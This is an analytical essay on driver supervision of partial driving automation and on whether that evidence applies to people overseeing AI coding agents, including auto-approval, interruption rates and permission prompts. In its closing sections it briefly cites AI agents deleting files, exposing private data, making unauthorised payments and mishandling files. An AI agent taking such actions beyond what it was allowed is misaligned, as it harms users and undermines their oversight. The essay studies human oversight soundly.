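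Reagan and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment on partial automation in which Schwarz and colleagues told drivers to stay vigilant for a failure. The drivers took up other tasks anyway, and then failed to recover when an unexpected failure came. The instruction makes it harder to argue that nobody had told them the automation could fail.

Not every controlled study finds that drivers relax. McDonnell and colleagues tested drivers on set routes before and after six weeks with a Level 2 car. On the first drive, workload was about the same with and without automation. After six weeks, it was higher with automation than in manual driving, although on an easy interstate it had fallen since the first drive. Supervising a car can be hard work for people who do it conscientiously, and drivers have a particular reason to do so when they are being tested.

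The simulator and road studies agree most closely about steering. Reagan and colleagues cite two early simulator studies suggesting that automating steering reduces attention more than adaptive cruise control does. In the 2021 Volvo trial, drivers were more disengaged with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but not with adaptive cruise control alone. The Mercedes data show an effect from cruise control alone and a larger one with lane centring added. Because the studies have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence that automation changes attention than any single study.

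Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that drivers who keep their eyes on the road are not necessarily supervising the system. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues in which drivers wrongly predicted what the automation would do. Those drivers had their eyes on the threat and their hands on the wheel, so cameras alone would have recorded them as attentive.

### How often drivers stopped supervising altogether

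The people in these studies volunteered and knew that cameras were recording them. Most people would behave better under those conditions, so the recordings probably understate how often drivers read, text or take their hands off the wheel when alone. The samples were also unusual, since 12 of Mueller's 14 drivers were men and 17 of the 29 in the Volvo study had taken graduate courses. Both groups were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as its automation, and a month is too short to show their long-term habits.

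The Tesla recordings show Autopilot before the recall, when the car prompted drivers to apply force to the wheel. None covers FSD (Supervised) with the cabin camera as the main check on the driver. Mueller and colleagues report that NHTSA commissioned Virginia Tech in 2022 to collect field data on driver-monitoring safeguards over several years, and that the collection has begun.

Within those limits, the cameras recorded many small changes in attention and few cases in which a driver seemed to stop supervising. Lockouts ended Autopilot use in about 1.3 percent of the 1,233 trips in Mueller's data, and even those drivers may have been watching the road some of the time. In the Volvo study, group C's drivers manipulated a phone for less than 1 percent of their time on Pilot Assist. Group A's drivers did so for 6.3 percent of their time in the second half of the trial, but that is less than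 four minutes of driving.

The studies are much less informative about sleep. Neither IIHS team listed sleep among the behaviours its analysts coded, and both lost recordings made in the dark, when drivers are most likely to fall asleep.

One driver also accounted for three-quarters of the lockouts, the longest failures to respond, and ten of the 14 drivers had none. Such drivers could be common or rare among Autopilot users. Even if the 14 had been a random sample, finding one such driver would be consistent with a true share of about 0.2 to 34 percent.

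## What drivers say, buy and switch off

In-car cameras record where drivers look, but researchers have to ask drivers what they believe the car can do and rely on them to answer honestly. Surveys and sales figures also cover people the recordings mostly miss, such as owners who leave driver assistance off and drivers who would never ride in a self-driving car.

### What 604 regular users said

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports an IIHS survey of 604 Americans who regularly used a Level 2 system in 2021. Of these, 200 had Super Cruise, 202 had Autopilot and 202 had Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which requires hands on the wheel. The researchers used vehicle records to contact some of them by phone and found the rest through online survey panels.

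| | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds, system on | 54% | 22% | 44% |
| Look away for more than a few seconds, system off | 12% | 10% | 19% |
| Text, system on | 49% | 19% | 44% |
| Text, system off | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| Think looking away that long is safe, system on | 76% | 27% | 36% |
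| Think texting is safe, system on | 60% | 14% | 32% |

The rows on looking away and texting count everyone who said they did so at least sometimes.

IIHS announced the results in the first row under the title *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). The title claims more than the answers show. The researchers asked whether drivers had ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself without their supervision, so someone who had felt that way only once could say yes. Most of those who said yes were thinking of free-flowing highway traffic. Some may have misunderstood the question or the car. For example, 22 percent of the Super Cruise users who said yes included low-speed local roads, where Super Cruise doesn't work.

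More than half of the Super Cruise users were comfortable not watching the road, but only 5 percent said they watched videos with the system on and 3 percent said they read. Most of the comfortable drivers apparently kept watching the road anyway, or looked away only for shorter distractions.

Drivers' beliefs about safety also differ from their behaviour. With Autopilot on, 44 percent of its users texted but only 32 percent called texting safe, so at least 12 percent texted without calling it safe. These drivers seem to accept a risk knowingly. With Autopilot off, 18 percent of the same group texted and 3 percent thought it safe, so at least 15 percent texted without thinking it safe, and the habit did not start with automation. When the system was on, the share who thought texting was safe rose by 29 points and the share who texted rose by 26. Mistaken belief could explain most of the extra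 texting, although people may also call something safe because they already do it.

The answers about sleep are less reliable. Ten percent of Autopilot users said they slept at least sometimes with the system on, and 6 percent said they did so with it off, a difference that could be due to chance. Some may have meant nodding off by accident, which drivers of ordinary cars also admit to. Others may have clicked through the list carelessly, since 9 percent reported using a laptop or tablet while driving without Autopilot. Two-thirds of the Tesla owners answered online, compared with a tenth of the Super Cruise owners.

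The survey also gives a rough idea of how many owners fool the driver monitoring. Among Autopilot users who had received a reminder while doing something else, 6 percent, or about eight people, said they had done something to stop the reminders so they could carry on. That is about 4 percent of the Autopilot users surveyed. Drivers' methods ranged from strapping a water bottle to the steering wheel to briefly touching the wheel, so the share with a defeat device was probably smaller, unless many people hid their use of one.

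Many more drivers welcomed the checks. Half of the Autopilot users felt "extremely safe" knowing that the car would alert inattentive drivers, and 57 percent called the reminders extremely helpful. Drivers who wanted to stop supervising would have little reason to praise the checks, although they may think other drivers need reminding. Among users who had experienced a lockout, 32 percent thought lockouts extremely helpful, compared with 43 percent of all Autopilot users.

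### Why ProPILOT users were more cautious

The 30-point gap between Autopilot and ProPILOT users is too large to be due to chance in groups of about 200. The way each system responds to steering may explain part of it. ProPILOT stays on when the driver steers within the lane, which keeps her involved, whereas Super Cruise pauses and Autopilot switches lane centring off. IIHS also points to names and advertising. Super Cruise commercials, for instance, showed drivers clapping along to a song.

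The owners also differed. A quarter of the Autopilot users were under 35, compared with 4 percent of the Super Cruise users. Both groups were about 70 percent male, while the ProPILOT group was almost evenly split between men and women. Mueller and colleagues could not separate the effect of the system from differences in who buys it. A cautious person may choose a family Nissan, and would also have been cautious in a Tesla.

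Better performance does not seem to explain why Autopilot users were more comfortable. Among them, 48 percent said the car had once done something unexpected that forced them to intervene, about twice the share in either of the other groups. But they had generally owned their cars for longer, which gave them more time to see a mistake and to get used to the system afterwards.

### Relaxed with Autopilot, tense with FSD

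*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports video interviews with 103 Tesla drivers, held between February and June 2022. The researchers recruited the drivers through Reddit, Facebook, Twitter, Discord, YouTube, Instagram and two Tesla owners' forums, so the group consisted of enthusiasts. Of these drivers, 91 percent were men and 30 percent were engineers. Most (82 percent) had both Autopilot and FSD Beta. At the time, Tesla gave FSD Beta only to selected owners, including people with a high score for safe driving.

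Even in this group, drivers described serious misuse of Autopilot. Some had hung weights on the steering wheel or slept while using it, and many said that their eyes, hands and feet had become more relaxed with experience. Twenty-two relied on Autopilot too much, by their own accounts, for example by expecting it to keep them safe when they were distracted or impaired. The true number could be higher, because the interviewers asked open questions and counted only the people who raised the subject. The count can't be applied to Tesla owners in general, because people who join forums about their cars are not typical owners.

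The drivers described FSD Beta very differently from Autopilot. Seventy-three said Autopilot reduced their workload, while 25 said FSD Beta increased it, and 19 found FSD Beta stressful because they had to be ready for a mistake at any moment. They supervised FSD Beta more carefully because its behavior repeatedly showed them that they needed to.

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) used the same interviews to study why drivers take back control. Distrust was a common reason. One driver, describing a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic, said "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out" how the car would handle it. Some of these interventions may have been unnecessary.

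Several drivers switched FSD Beta off when they were tired because they knew it needed close attention. Others had counted on Autopilot to protect them when they were impaired. The difference suggests that people's willingness to let a system drive depends heavily on how easy it seems to supervise.

Other people also affected whether drivers used the system. Passengers disliked having no control or being thrown about by sudden movements, so drivers took over to spare them. Drivers also worried about confusing or angering the people around them. One felt like "the worst driver on the road" when the car signalled for a lane change it didn't need, and wanted a bumper sticker to apologise. These drivers were acting out of consideration or embarrassment, and some might have left the system on if they had been alone on an empty road.

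### Switching off without wanting control

Many of the other reasons had little to do with wanting to stay in charge. Drivers in a hurry took over because FSD Beta was too slow and law-abiding. Some didn't bother with it on a short trip to buy lunch, or took over because it could not get out of a driveway. One said, "I don't want to babysit the car", and found it easier to drive. That driver objected to the work of supervision and would presumably be glad of a car that could drive itself without it.

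Drivers often stopped using the system for a while after it performed badly. One driver stopped for about a month after his or her Tesla braked from 80 to about 40 mph on an open interstate for no visible reason. Others tested each new software version on the same stretch of road and, if it did badly, waited for the next one. These drivers seem to have been judging the product rather than objecting to delegation, since a software update should not remove a dislike of delegating.

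The clearest evidence that people value control for its own sake came from drivers who enjoy driving. They switched the system off, but only for an afternoon on mountain roads or for a few seconds to accelerate hard away from a traffic light. At least one turned it back on once the car was up to speed. Drivers like these might drive themselves when they enjoy it and leave the commute to the system.

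Disuse was also common among owners who were not enthusiasts. While screening people for its 2021 survey, IIHS turned away 256 owners who had one of the three systems but never or almost never used it. They make up about 30 percent of the total if the 604 regular users are included. This figure is rough because neither group was a random sample. The survey doesn't cover these owners' reasons because IIHS screened them out. Even among regular Autopilot users, 57 percent used it only on some drives.

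FSD's mileage gives a more recent estimate. Early in 2026, drivers covered about 20 million miles a day on FSD, or roughly 16 to 18 miles for each active subscription. If subscribers typically drive 1,000 miles a month, or about 33 miles a day, FSD did about half of their driving. The share probably varies widely between drivers. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study of 17 FSD users, includes several who used it for at least 90 percent of their driving and one who used it for less than half. The researchers found participants partly through X, and one participant referred others, so heavy users were probably overrepresented.

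### What FSD sales show

Tesla now publishes the number of active FSD subscriptions because Musk's pay depends partly on it. Despite the name, the number includes people who bought FSD outright, but it excludes free trials. The table combines Tesla's figures with third-quarter 2026 figures from 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*.

| Quarter | Active FSD subscriptions | Cars delivered to date | Subscriptions as a share of cars |
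|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 0.95 million | 8.0 million | 12% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.10 million | 8.9 million | 12% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.48 million | 9.7 million | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 1.74 million | about 10.2 million | 17% |

There is about one active FSD customer for every six cars Tesla has delivered. This ratio understates take-up among people who could buy FSD, because deliveries include cars that have since been scrapped and cars in countries that have not approved it. It also overstates how many owners use FSD, because someone who bought it years ago and never switches it on still counts as active. In mid-2026, 55 percent of the customers had bought it outright, according to InsideEVs.

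New buyers look much keener. Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026) reports that more than 75 percent of Teslas delivered in North America in the third quarter came with an FSD subscription, up from 55 percent in the second. This is hard to reconcile with a strong general reluctance to delegate, at least among Tesla buyers. Still, with Autopilot no longer standard, some buyers may be subscribing just to get basic automated steering. InsideEVs also found it unclear whether the 55 percent included new buyers on the 30-day free trial, who were not yet paying for FSD.

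The number of owners who pay for FSD depends partly on its price. Tesla once charged as much as $15,000 for it and later $8,000. At the current $99 a month, an owner who would use FSD for 250 hours a year would pay about $4.75 an hour. One who would use it for 50 hours would pay almost $24 an hour, and could decline because of the price even if willing to delegate driving. Tesla also has a reason to increase subscriptions, because ten million active subscriptions is one of the targets in Musk's pay package, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026).

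Free trials could help distinguish owners who object to the price of FSD from those who are reluctant to use it. Suppose 100 owners get a free month, 70 use FSD regularly during it and 25 of those subscribe afterwards. The other 45 regular users were willing to delegate, but not at $99 a month. Only the 30 who did not use it regularly might be reluctant, and some of them may just have disliked how it drove. Tesla does not appear to have published how many owners use the trials or how many subscribe afterwards. Musk said that FSD's take-up was much higher than the 2 percent given in media reports, according to 42HOW's *Tesla's AI Advancements* (2025), but overall take-up would not show how many people used a trial and then refused to pay.

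### Fear of self-driving cars

The best-known evidence of public reluctance is an annual survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation. In January 2025 it interviewed just over 1,000 US drivers and found that 61 percent were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66 percent a year earlier (F&I Magazine, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025). Only 13 percent would trust one, up from 9 percent (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). About a quarter gave neither answer.

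The changes are small, and with about 1,000 people in each survey, sampling error alone could move the share who are afraid by around four points. Interest in the technology's development fell from 18 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2025.

AAA's headline figures on fear combine two possible causes. Some people may dislike giving up control to any machine, however safe. Others may think today's cars are not good enough, which is a judgment about performance and may be correct. A survey could separate them by asking whether people would ride in a car that independent tests had shown to be ten times safer than a good human driver. Refusals would then be better evidence of a lasting reluctance to give up control.

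### Do fear and overreliance conflict?

Most Americans fear self-driving cars, yet 42 percent of regular Autopilot users have felt comfortable not watching the road. The simplest explanation is that these are different people. Even if every active FSD subscription belonged to an American, subscribers would make up less than 1 percent of the country's drivers, and AAA's sample would include fewer than ten of them. IIHS excluded owners who hardly used their systems, and those owners are probably more fearful.

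The two surveys also asked about different things. AAA's respondents imagined riding in a car that drives itself, perhaps without any way to intervene. The Autopilot users described a car they knew, with a steering wheel and a brake pedal. A driver can insist on being able to take over and still not watch the road, but a brake pedal is of little use to someone who doesn't see a stopped truck ahead. Surveys in which people say they want a human in control may therefore not show that they are willing to watch the road.

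The same population can fear self-driving cars and overestimate driver-assistance systems. An earlier AAA survey found a large rise in fear of self-driving vehicles, and it also found that 22 percent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive the car without any supervision, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. Some of them may have been afraid because of that belief, since someone who thinks Autopilot drives alone has more reason to worry about the Tesla in the next lane than someone who knows that its driver is supposed to be watching.

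A third possibility is that experience turns fearful people into complacent ones. Consistent with this, an older AAA survey reported by Automotive Fleet found that owners of cars with semi-autonomous features were 75 percent more likely than other drivers to trust self-driving technology. AAA suggested that gradual experience could ease people's fears. But people who already trust the technology are also more likely to buy it, which would produce the same gap even if nobody changed their mind. AAA's yearly results can't settle the question either, because they show how the public's average has moved, not whether individuals who were once afraid have become complacent.

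Studies that follow the same drivers over time are better suited to this question, but they have been small and short. In the four-week Volvo trial, growing familiarity seemed to lead some people to leave the system off and others to pay less attention while it was on. Drivers also told Nordhoff and colleagues that they had relaxed over time, but they were recalling months of change in a single interview, and the interviews included only people who had kept using the systems.

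The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* trained 30 people to use a Level 2 car, then recorded them on camera as they commuted in it for six to eight weeks, long enough for habits to form. But like the Volvo trial, it relied on volunteers who were willing to take such a car home. To find out whether fear gives way to overreliance, researchers would have to recruit drivers who say they are afraid, measure their beliefs before they first use the system, and track both those who give up on it and those who come to like it.

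## Whether the driving evidence applies to AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a user, such as editing files, sending emails or booking travel. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. A coding agent may ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can study the request, approve it without reading it, or turn off these requests.

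Some drivers stop supervising a Level 2 system despite alarms and danger to their own lives. Many AI agent tasks carry less immediate danger, so users may stop supervising agents at least as readily as drivers stop watching the road.

### Who compares agents with cars

*Would you trust a car to make a life-or-death decision for you?* (2025), a blog post from the software company SAS, warns that better self-driving technology tempts drivers to tune out and says "the same is true for AI agents". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, reach a similar view from research on automation in general. Applying Bainbridge's argument to agents, they say that the more an agent does, the less prepared its user is to step in. They also point out that an agent can produce plans, commands and text faster than anyone can review them.

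Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who advised NHTSA on safety, argues in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023) that self-driving software and language models both rely on statistical guesswork and fail in ways that are hard to predict. In slides for a talk, *Deploying AI*, she extends these lessons to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". Her focus is system failures and regulation, not how willingly users delegate. But if failures are unpredictable, users can infer less from a run of successes about what the system will do next.

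Her research on attention is more relevant. She told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that in a four-hour simulated drive, people's brain activity fell on average after about 20 minutes, even when they were driving themselves. Someone who reviews an agent's work all afternoon may tire too, although reading commands is a different task from watching a road.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that people will always be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks alone, but that the resulting risks "will act as a natural check against ceding too much control". They expect this check to come mostly from market forces, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. One of their examples is the self-driving industry, which Waymo leads after taking a cautious approach, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving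 unit had worse safety practices and failed.

That comparison covers a few companies that differed in other ways as well. Tesla also fits the argument awkwardly. The essay left open how much Tesla's attitude to safety would hurt the company, and since then FSD subscriptions have grown while Tesla has relaxed its driver monitoring.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect individual users to supervise every step. They predict that if a person must approve each action, either the person will start approving without checking or a less safe product will outcompete the one that requires approval. They have more confidence in audits, automatic monitoring and limits on what a system can access. The driving evidence is therefore a reason not to rely on each user's vigilance, but it is little help in predicting whether an employer would restrict an agent that its staff would happily leave unsupervised.

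*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE scale as an example of how levels can anchor regulation, then adopts a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Feng and colleagues name the levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that a developer can set the level independently of the agent's capability, and so could require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action.

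A Level 2 driver, who must watch constantly, has no exact counterpart on that scale. An approver responds only when the agent gets stuck or needs consent, which is closer to the driver's role at SAE Level 3. An observer can watch the agent and shut it off but cannot redirect it. Evidence from Level 2 cars applies best to people meant to watch an agent while it works, and less well to people who wait for it to request help or consent.

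### Does less danger mean less supervision?

Some drivers stop supervising, but danger deters only drivers who recognise it. A driver who thinks the car will brake for a stopped truck isn't overcoming fear when he picks up his phone, so his behaviour doesn't show that he would supervise even less if he had less to lose. The argument is strongest for drivers who know the risk and accept it.

Many agent tasks seem less dangerous than driving. Narayanan and Kapoor describe booking travel and customer service as far less consequential, although errors there are still costly. Cummings wrote in 2023 that a language model could be expected at worst to produce nonsense, whereas a self-driving car could kill someone. That contrast is weaker for agents, because they act as well as write. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can delete files, expose private data and make unauthorised payments.

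Rare harms can also add up over a long task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, make up 0.8 percent of the actions its models take for outside developers. If each action independently had a 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of including at least one. But irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, and most emails to customers do no harm.

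Even if each error is minor, frequent errors can make close supervision worthwhile. In the earlier illustration, an hour of watching the road prevented about $300 of expected harm. Suppose a user who watches an agent would catch one error every two hours. If each error costs $20 to fix later, an hour of watching saves $10, and most users would reasonably spend that hour on something else. If each error costs $600, an hour of watching saves $300, about as much as watching the road.

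People seem to supervise more when they have more to lose. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 448 Microsoft developers who said they would accept less AI autonomy on work they were responsible for. This supports the argument's assumption about stakes, but the developers reported what they would accept, not what they did.

### How the conditions differ

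| Condition | Level 2 car | Coding agent | Likely effect on supervision of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| When errors show | Usually within seconds | Seconds for a failed test, perhaps months for a security flaw | Closer if errors show early, looser if they stay hidden |
| Whether the user can undo them | Not after a crash | Often, by restoring an earlier version | Looser |
| What supervision involves | Watching a road where little happens | Reading long output or answering repeated requests | Looser |
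| Who can see the user's conduct | Cabin camera, police, other motorists | Perhaps the employer or vendor, through logs | Uncertain |
| How often the system asks | Repeated reminders | At every action, once for a plan or session, or never | Looser |

Unlike a car traveling at 70 mph, a coding agent can also stop and wait for its user to answer a question, which removes much of the time pressure that makes taking over a car difficult. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Pausing helps only if the agent does it at the right moments, and Anthropic cautions that it may not.

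Hidden errors make agents harder to supervise. An agent may expose a password while producing code that works, and a colleague who reviews the code will see nothing wrong. The user then counts a failure as a success and may trust the agent more. But users can check reversible work after the agent has finished. Passi and Singh (*The Oversight Fallacy*, 2026) treat such auditing as one of three main oversight practices, along with real-time monitoring and steering. A user can ignore an agent for an hour and still supervise it by reading every change afterward, but a driver who looks up after an hour may be too late to prevent a crash.

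*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who would have to answer hundreds of prompts per session if they approved every action. At ten seconds each, 300 prompts would take 50 minutes. Reading them carefully may not help much, because prompts often show a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Users could learn to approve prompts without thinking, much as Autopilot drivers learned to answer reminders and carry on with what they were doing.

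Developers have therefore tried to make agents ask for approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that it cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent by automatically approving actions inside a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach. Other products ask the user to approve a whole plan. Broad permissions save more effort, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner which found that permission given in advance may not fit a later context. For example, a user who lets an agent delete anything in a folder might later store the only copy of a document there.

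Turning off an AI agent's approval prompts differs from hanging a weight on a steering wheel. The vendor provides the setting, and using it may be reasonable if the sandbox is secure or the work is easy to check. Counting every automatic approval as misuse would exaggerate how many users fail to supervise their agents.

### How supervision changed with experience

Anthropic's study compares most directly with the driving research because it tracks both approval and interruption as people gain experience. It covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when users had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent.

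Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that users had changed how they supervised. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to stop it midway if something goes wrong. A fall in approvals alone therefore doesn't show that people have stopped watching.

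The interruptions are limited evidence that experienced users were watching closely. Anthropic notes that these users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent provided missing context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can notice that an agent is stuck without following its work. The Decoder interpreted the same study to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91 percent of turns still passed without an interruption, and the user may or may not have been watching those turns.

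The two averages could also come from different sessions. Suppose experienced users never interrupt in the 40 percent of sessions with automatic approval, and interrupt 15 percent of turns in the other 60 percent. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the average is 9 percent. Ruling this out would require the interruption rate within automatically approved sessions.

The most experienced users were unusual, too. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in mid-February must have averaged about five or more a day. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it by then, as some cautious drivers may have done in the Volvo trial.

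People may also intervene less because the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic thinks users still give its models less autonomy than the models could handle, which might suggest that users are reluctant to delegate. It cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. But METR's figure is human working time, as Anthropic points out, and Claude may finish the same task much faster. The figure is also for a 50 percent success rate, so users who want better odds have good reason to assign shorter tasks. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in finding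 that people could use it more.

### What independent data add

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. This is a low threshold, because it would count a developer who often approves requests to read files without close review but checks every deletion. Still, the result shows that checking an agent's finished work and checking its actions are separate habits.

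Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. They may have known the risk and accepted it for convenience. But heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more approval prompts, so the awareness may not have come before the habit. The sample was also not representative. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and kept about a third of the 583 submissions after screening for quality.

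In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, the share of users who do this could be anywhere from about 54 to 96 percent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that practitioners may keep approving out of fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver. The same causes could explain the rise in automatic approval that Anthropic attributes to growing trust. Continued manual approval does not prove that someone is supervising, either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) notes that a user can keep reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention.

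Incident reports have the same selection problem as crash files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, of which 80 (28 percent) involved automatic approval. Users ran 20 to 40 percent of Claude Code sessions that way. If the same was true of agent sessions generally, 28 percent is roughly what we'd expect even if automatic approval made no difference. But the reports cover other products and uses, so they can't show that automatic approval is safe.

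When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy, over half of the answers were requests for agents that have firm limits, show what they are doing or can undo it. Participants in *Options, Not Clicks* chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often when they used a tool the researchers had designed to offer them. These users wanted to restrict what an agent could damage, but they did not necessarily want to spend more time watching it.
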